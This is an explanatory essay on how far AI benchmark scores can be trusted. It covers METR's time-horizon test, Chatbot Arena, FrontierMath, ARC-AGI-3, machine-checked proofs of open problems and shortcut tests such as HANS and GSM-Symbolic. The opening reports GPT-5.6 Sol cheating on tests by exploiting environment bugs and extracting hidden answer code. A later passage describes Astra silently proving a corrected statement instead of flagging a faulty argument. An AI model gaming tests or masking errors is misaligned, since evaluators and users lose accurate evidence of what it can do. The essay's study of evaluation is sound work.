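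When testers catch a model exploiting a test, they have to decide how to score the attempt. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, faced this decision in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks, records how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve reaches 50 per cent is the model's time horizon. A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

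METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
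|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. If the model passes nearly all of them, the crossing point lies beyond anything METR tested, and the estimate becomes a guess. If METR leaves out the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

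None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving those attempts out assumes that the model cheated at random, but it may have cheated mostly when it was stuck. Counting them as successes equates breaking a test with doing the work. A customer who wants a working program should prefer the lowest figure, because a program that only fools its tests is worthless. Someone worried about what a model could break into has reason to treat cheating as an ability in its own right.

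Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That judgment is sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't also serve as independent evidence for it.

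OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post, because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Choosing which score to publish

Even a sound test can mislead if a company runs it many times and publishes only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing models, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of their contests, ignoring ties.

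In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million contests and found that the Arena had let a few companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. OpenAI disclosed that its unicorn story took ten tries, but the Arena's visitors couldn't tell how many versions a company had tested to get a published score.

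To find out how much luck can affect scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the difference. A company that published only the higher score would have moved up several places without improving its model. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

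Meta's versions presumably differed, so the company could also pick the one whose style voters liked most. Singh and colleagues couldn't see Meta's private scores, so they showed how much a company could gain but not how much Meta gained.

Companies with more models on the site also collect more of its visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. People sometimes call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it.

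Most of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena, and they disclose this in the paper. They had a motive to find that the rules favoured bigger rivals. But any company that can enter a model twice can repeat the experiment with identical copies, so readers don't have to take its result on trust.

### When many tests agree

Defenders of benchmarks rightly point out that flaws can lower scores as well as raise them. Strict tests reject good programs, awkward answer formats make models fail questions they understand, and an audit may raise a model's estimated ability. Flaws that stay the same also matter less when measuring progress. If a tenth of the questions are impossible, last year's model and this year's both lose those points. Contamination, however, tends to grow as questions spread online and newer models train on more recent text. A rising score on an old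 public test is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a rising score on new questions.

They can also point out that scores have risen on many tests at once, which a leak of one test can't explain. Like the evidence that Chen and colleagues gather, this argument is weaker if the tests share flaws.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025), who also worked on the review of 445 papers, measured how closely such scores move together. The study used the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of puzzle, on topics such as logic, sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them around. The average correlation between pairs of puzzles was 0.64, where 1 means that two puzzles rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. After Kearns adjusted for the models' size, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains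 only part of the agreement.

Earlier researchers had interpreted this kind of agreement as a sign of general ability. In a standard statistical model of Kearns's data, a single factor did account for 72 per cent of the variation that the puzzles shared. But when he built a model in which ability depends on size and scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, that factor split into two large ones, of 41 and 36 per cent. He concludes that general ability is best explained as a stand-in for size.

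That conclusion goes too far. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size. It produced nearly the same split, so the curve seems to have broken up the single factor. If bigger models do better because they are more capable, the ability is real even though size predicts it. On puzzles that weren't used to fit it, his method predicted scores with a lower average error than an earlier method, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

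Desai and colleagues tested the labels more directly. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but mostly they didn't. The researchers also predicted which questions each model would get right. Using separate ability scores for a reasoning test and a knowledge test, instead of one score for both, improved the predictions by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The method can detect a difference where one exists, since it clearly separated tests of whether models refuse harmful requests from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones.

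They also found that benchmarks can agree because they are scored in the same way. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When the researchers distinguished only between tests marked by a language model and all others, the effect of subject disappeared. Refusal is a safety behaviour, not a capability, so this result may not apply to capability tests in general. But it shows that benchmarks with the same marking method provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

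Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *s* is 1 and the model's ability is two units above the difficulty, it should score about 88 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores together. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. An old benchmark on which every new model gets nearly full marks has little influence on their ranking.

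One leaked or broken benchmark can't move the index far if the others are sound. But the index doesn't protect against a fault that most of its benchmarks share, such as companies training hard on the kinds of question used in benchmarks. New and secret tests, such as FrontierMath in mathematics and ARC-AGI in visual puzzles, help more with that, because a model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. A long rise in the index that includes such tests is strong evidence that models have become better at a wide range of tasks with checkable answers, but a gap of a point or two between rival models is weak evidence that one is better.

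The index also assumes a single underlying ability, so its steady rise can't prove that such an ability exists. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that one number summarises capability tests reasonably well, but they don't show what that number measures. It could be reasoning, knowledge, skill at following instructions or a mixture that changes from one generation of models to the next. Two models with the same index score could also differ, with one better at programming and the other at medicine, so the score wouldn't help a hospital choose between them.

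## Hard and unsolved problems as evidence

Defenders of language models build their best argument on unsolved problems, whose answers cannot have leaked into the training data. When a model does well on an old exam, a sceptic can say that the training data contained the questions, that the company published only its best run, or that the marking was lax. If a model proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, it cannot have copied the solution, and its earlier failed attempts don't weaken the proof. A program also could not produce a long proof by chance. The defenders conclude that the system can do research mathematics, even if nobody knows how. After all, mathematicians accepted Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without a theory of how his brain had produced it.

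The reasoning is good, but its premises hold much better in some cases than in others. Evidence of this kind is strong when:

- the problem is new, so that no solution or close variant exists in anything the system could have read, including drafts that users typed into it;
- the answer is secret or unknown, so that nobody could have trained the system on it;
- someone fixes the budget in advance, including computing, time and human help;
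- someone reports every attempt, failures included;
- the checking doesn't depend on the developer.

Each condition lowers the probability in the odds formula that a system without the ability would have succeeded. Novelty and checking are enough to support a claim that a model found one proof, but a claim that it can solve problems of that kind also needs a budget and a full list of attempts, because a success rate can't be calculated without them.

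### FrontierMath and its funder

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, which specialists wrote for it and Epoch mostly keeps secret. Models may search the web and run code before submitting a final answer. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best systems.

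OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but this became widely known only in January 2025, a month after the company announced a record score on the original problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 problems on the easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. On Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions, and Epoch holds back the other 20.

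Outsiders can use the held-out problems to test whether this access helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it didn't have. On the easier tiers, it solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of those whose solutions Epoch had withheld. Epoch considers neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them came from the held-out set. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it has, the models should have done consistently better on those.

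The same reasoning limits how much of Astra's score OpenAI's access to the problems could explain. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, leaving 43. Even if all seven came from the held-out set, 13 held-out problems would remain, so a model that solved only the problems OpenAI had seen would have scored at most 70 per cent. Unless OpenAI has since obtained the rest, its access can't account for a score of 97.6 per cent.

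The corrections also mean that the 5 and the 97.6 per cent come from different tests, but this hardly affects the comparison. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, 5 per cent of the original 50 would be only about 8 per cent of the sound ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Outsiders can't find such errors because the questions are secret. The test also marks only the final answer, so a model gets full credit for a correct guess based on a pattern it never proved.

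### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC test in 2019 because he thought that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, which requires some control over what it already knows. His puzzles therefore rely only on "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood: objects persist, some things pursue goals, and small collections can be counted and compared by shape. Solving them requires no language or facts about the world, so training on most of the internet shouldn't help much.

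The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and that people can solve all of them. The test compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the median among people who finished it, so a win with many wasted actions scores lower than an efficient one. The games used for scoring are "semi-private", meaning that ARC Prize doesn't publish them, but whenever it tests a company's model, that company's computers receive them.

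When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two later models. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

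The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

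Whether a harness should count as part of a model's ability depends on what it supplies. Unlike the people who played the games, a model on the Standard harness forgets its reasoning after every move, apart from its notes, so the test partly measures how well it takes notes. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six when it could keep its reasoning. Letting a model keep its reasoning gives it no information about the game. If programmers who had played the games wrote hints into the harness, however, part of the score would be due to the programmers.

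The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of whether a current system can learn these games, while 62.7 is the figure to compare with 0.50. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, says its product raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. That claim is harder to use, because a vendor's result like this would be strong evidence only if its programmers had never been able to play the games tested.

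Astra's efficiency is more surprising than its score. On the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it reports that it was wrong. It designed the test to expose a weakness in models, so it has little reason to exaggerate when a model stops showing that weakness.

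The games are new, but the genre has been public since March, and developers can practise on the published examples or make up thousands of similar games. The rise from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent in six months may reflect such practice as well as a general gain in learning. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

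### The Erdős problems, before and after

In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the solutions were not new. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician outside OpenAI who runs the website listing the problems, pointed this out, explaining that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, which made it useful as a search tool.

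Less than a year later, Bloom helped to build a much better test. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* begins with the mathematician Terence Tao's objections to the AI successes announced so far: companies don't announce failures, often leave out the cost, don't say how much experts helped, and may overlook earlier work. To address these, Bloom chose 65 open problems in advance, containing 68 conjectures. A solution to any of them, if found by a person, had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, an offline library of 476,000 papers, no internet and no human help.

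The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The testers also compared each submission's statement with a trusted copy, because a model could otherwise prove something easier, redefine a term, or assume the conclusion.

Astra settled two of the 68 problems (3 per cent), and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none. So few successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. The test harness also mistakenly charged Astra at another model's prices, about half the real ones, so Astra got nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by discarding a third solution that had really cost $405. They concede that the correction is imperfect, since Astra might have paced its spending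 differently if it had been given the correct remaining budget.

The discarded solution answered the first problem on Bloom's list. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for *n* = 4, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be, and conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if *n* is large enough.

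Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with bigger budgets and varied settings, and Astra solved five of the 68 in at least one attempt. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The pattern of successes is more informative than the total:

| Problem | Result | Solved in |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 attempts |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
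| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 |

Astra could solve two of the problems nearly every time and most of them not at all, so the 3 per cent isn't its chance of solving each problem. On a first look, its six solutions to problem 74 used three distinct arguments, which would be unlikely if it were reproducing an existing proof.

The scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument and then run out of money rebuilding background results that Lean's library lacks. First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, avoids this by having people grade the proofs. Its mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but never published. Thirty referees judged 39 written proofs from four AI systems without knowing who had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. These problems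 were probably easier than Bloom's.

Bloom had criticised people who used his website as a yardstick for AI, because many of the problems that models solved were obscure and could be solved with routine methods. He now makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, and calls AI's solutions to them "a watershed moment". His judgement carries more weight because he exposed the October 2025 claim.

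### Navier–Stokes and the reach of a machine check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an unreleased system had proved that they can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 copies of the model, communicating as agents, found the proof in 88 hours, and Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports a cost of millions of dollars.

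OpenAI disclosed more than companies usually do. It said it had tried all six open Millennium problems, so readers know that five attempts failed. But it didn't fix the budget, and the result was a joint effort between the agents and staff who knew where to direct them. When the agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents from the other problems to it and gave them that solution. Staff also collected useful ideas from each group of agents and passed them to the others.

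Novelty is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year and had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and "did not get an answer". OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The pair had not solved Navier–Stokes, so there was no finished answer to copy, but the hard part of a solution to an unsolved problem may still be in a user's chat history.

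The Lean proof gives good reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's 166-page paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they often prove different things. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker by a different route. They argue that nobody should trust OpenAI's paper just because the code passed, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the prize problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

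Mathematicians have learned little from either. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the paper "is not written for humans". That is a fair criticism of the paper's value to mathematics, but it isn't evidence against the model's ability to find proofs.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the company warned that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. The number counts successes and doesn't show how often the model failed. Even when the Lean code passes, someone has to confirm that it states the theorem in the paper's title and that the theorem was worth proving, which takes a lot of reading for 722 papers.

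Outside checking has since become more thorough. OpenAI announced in October that a model had solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. OpenAI had convened the committee, but others can repeat the check because the committee published the code. The 1,147-page written proof remains secret.

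Ten days later, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. The people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had vetted the statement beforehand as part of Mathlib, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

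The last step matters because Lean itself can have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a false proof. The same bug is unlikely to appear in checkers that different people wrote in different languages, and two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

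This proof is about as well checked as an unreadable proof can be. The Clay Institute will wait at least two years before it considers a prize. The proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a version of the problem he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. On the same day, he and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can break down with no outside force, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that nobody outside their team had checked this.

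### The enzyme claim

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, which makes it harder to settle who discovered what. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen then told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

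If the group is right, the enzyme system may be real and new to science, but Claude may already have had most of the answer. Searching the training data wouldn't reveal this, because the information came from a user. The dated conversations would show what the scientists already knew and what Claude added. Without them, it is plausible that Claude helped, but nobody can say how much.

The cases in this table meet the conditions to very different degrees:

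| Case | New problem | Answer secret or unknown | Budget fixed | All attempts reported | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | yes | partly | test conditions published | on a fixed set | final answers only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | new games, known genre | mostly | costs published | on a fixed set | yes |
| Erdős claim, 2025 | no | no | no | no | yes, and it failed |
| Erdős test, 2026 | yes | yes | yes, after a correction | yes | yes |
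| Navier–Stokes | disputed | yes | no | for the prize problems | theorem, not paper |
| 722 manuscripts | varies | varies | unclear | unclear | many, in Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | yes | yes | no | unclear | yes |
| Enzyme system | disputed | disputed | unclear | unclear | unclear |

Only the 2026 Erdős test does well in every column, though its headline is by far the least spectacular. An outsider can learn more about how often a model succeeds from its two solutions in 68 attempts, under known conditions, than from 722 manuscripts. The Riemann proof is better evidence of how much an expert can now achieve with a model's help.

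### From open problems to ordinary work

Astra's 66 failures in the Erdős test did no harm beyond their cost, because the checker accepted no proof in those cases. Most work has no such checker. A lawyer who received 66 useless memos and two brilliant ones would have to read all 68 to tell them apart. Success on problems with a reliable check is therefore much better evidence of how AI will perform on other tasks with one, such as programming against a thorough set of tests, than of how it will perform on legal advice or medical notes.

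It is also unsafe to assume that a model that can do something very hard can do the easy version. Bastounis and colleagues show an exchange in which a user gave Astra a short, faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof based on the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Because the statement is true and the code passed, a user who looked only at the result of the check would have concluded that the faulty argument was sound. Astra can refute a conjecture from 1931, but with this piece of school algebra it did not do what a careful assistant would, which is to translate the argument as given and report that it fails.

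Solving a problem that was really open rules out the simplest deflationary explanation, that the model retrieved a complete solution, but the model may still have recombined known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often do this, and that even experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from repackaged old ones. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished the job by the 1990s. But much good human mathematics also recombines known ideas.

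Bubeck argues that long proofs require a system to find and repair its own errors, but when a model works in Lean, the software finds the errors and the model only has to repair them. The Navier–Stokes agents would be a better example, since they finished their argument before Astra translated it into Lean. But if the paper and the code contain different proofs, the Lean check doesn't establish that the agents' own argument was free of mistakes. Mathematicians will have to read the 166 pages to determine whether it was.

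The Navier–Stokes work also used about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books. No mathematician goes through that much text to find a proof, so the system as a whole didn't work the way a person would. Blind trial and error wouldn't have found the proof either, because there are far too many possible texts to try, as with Block's look-up table. Something in the model must have steered the search towards promising steps. It could have been a grasp of how fluids behave or an enormous stock of patterns from published proofs, and the finished proof would look the same either way.

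## Controlled tests for shortcuts

Researchers can test for a shortcut by changing a feature of the question that shouldn't matter and checking whether the answers stay correct. Psychologists used this method with animals long before language models existed.

### The horse that seemed to calculate

In Berlin in the early 1900s, retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, handle fractions and tell the time. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Von Osten believed in the horse's abilities, and Hans could answer strangers too.

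In a study published in 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse Hans could see the questioner. In the figures usually quoted, Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the answer and 6 per cent when the questioner didn't. Hans also failed when blinkers hid the questioner from him. Neither change makes a sum harder, so Hans can't have been working out the answers.

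Pfungst then found the shortcut. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and when the taps reached the right number they straightened up a little without realising it. Hans started tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when they straightened up. Pfungst could start him tapping by leaning forward without asking a question, which is much better evidence for the explanation than the horse's failures alone.

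An animal can also pass this kind of test. In 2004, researchers in Leipzig studied Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of about 200 objects. The owner waited with Rico in one room and told him to fetch objects from another, so nobody could cue him by glancing at the right one. He brought the right object 37 times out of 40. This established that Rico could match names to objects, but he might have learned each word as an order to fetch a particular thing rather than as a name.

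### A test named after the horse

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a test for language models. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. The researchers suspected that models trained on a standard collection of such pairs had learned to answer yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This rule usually gave the right answer, since 2,158 pairs in the collection supported it and only 261 contradicted it.

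HANS has 30,000 pairs of sentences, and the suspected rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. BERT, a 2018 Google model, got about 84 per cent of ordinary pairs right. On HANS, BERT and the other models McCoy and his colleagues tested were nearly always right when the rule was right, but usually wrong when it was wrong, often more than 90 per cent of the time. Guessing would have got half of those pairs right. The errors were the ones the rule predicted, whereas a low total score could have had many causes.

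BERT largely stopped making these mistakes once the researchers added similar pairs to its training data. In 2020 Lifu Tu and colleagues found that larger models, trained on more text, did better even without the added pairs, apparently because they learned more from the few counterexamples in the ordinary data. HANS is now mainly of historical interest. It has been public for seven years, so a 2026 model may have seen it in training, and a perfect score would be weak evidence that the model avoids shortcuts.

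A subtler version of the problem lasted longer. McCoy and other colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places. The decoding method doesn't depend on what the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages made of likely word sequences and only 13 per cent of unlikely ones. In 2024, o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, decoded 92 per cent of the most likely messages and 47 per cent of the least likely. So o1 was much better at the task but still relied partly on guessing what people usually write.

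### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In their 2023 paper "Reasoning or Reciting?", Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues paired eleven ordinary tasks with versions that changed one convention. Models played chess with the knights and bishops on each other's starting squares, or predicted the output of a programming language that counts from one instead of zero. In base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine, 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. Adapting to that change requires knowing how addition works, not just having memorised sums.

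GPT-4 was nearly perfect at base-10 arithmetic but much worse in base 9. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check whether models understood the changed rule, and found that misunderstanding it did not explain most of the drop. The models still did better than chance on many of the altered tasks, which pure recitation can't explain. In 2023, GPT-4 seems to have had methods that worked beyond the familiar case, but not reliably.

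ARC-AGI-3 tests the same ability but is harder, because players have to discover the rules instead of following a stated change. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with the Standard harness, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to how well the best current models can handle unfamiliar rules. Astra might still do worse in base 9 than in base 10, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't compare familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task.

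### The same word problem with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the method to GSM8K, the benchmark of school arithmetic. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same steps. In harder versions they added one or two clauses that changed the calculation. In another set, called NoOp, they added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

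| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra steps or so | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, hypothesised that current models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated steps from their training data. The first two columns support this only weakly, because the small models lost six to eight points and GPT-4o lost almost nothing.

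Scores also varied between the 50 sets of questions, which the Apple team found striking. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two colleagues reply that chance alone would produce such variation. If a model has an independent probability *p* of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100*p*(1 − *p*)). For Llama3-8B-instruct, which got 74 of the original questions right, that is about 4.4 points, so most of its scores should fall between roughly 65 and 83. Its actual scores fell between about 69 and 81.

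Ivanova and her colleagues also found that the new questions could be harder. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, but the published template for new versions picks a number between 100 and 500. They estimated that the bigger numbers in this template alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through addition errors, close to the 5.9 points it lost overall. One template can't account for the whole benchmark, but *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) confirmed that the new questions contain systematically larger numbers.

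Długosz and colleagues reran the test on 20 of the original models, all small enough to download, using a statistical method that accounts for the 50 versions of each question not being independent. Only eight models' scores changed significantly, and four of those changes were no longer significant after adjusting for the larger numbers in the new versions. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

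The other twelve models may also have been affected, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points is easy to miss. By the Apple team's count, 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on a typical new set, which looks like more than luck. But the models all answered the same 100 questions, and if those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would score higher on them.

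The eight affected models didn't all fail for the same reason. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, which suggests that large numbers were its main problem. The smallest, Gemma-2b, held up when prompted to list the quantities before solving the problem. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. They tested no recent models.

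### Kiwis that were a bit small

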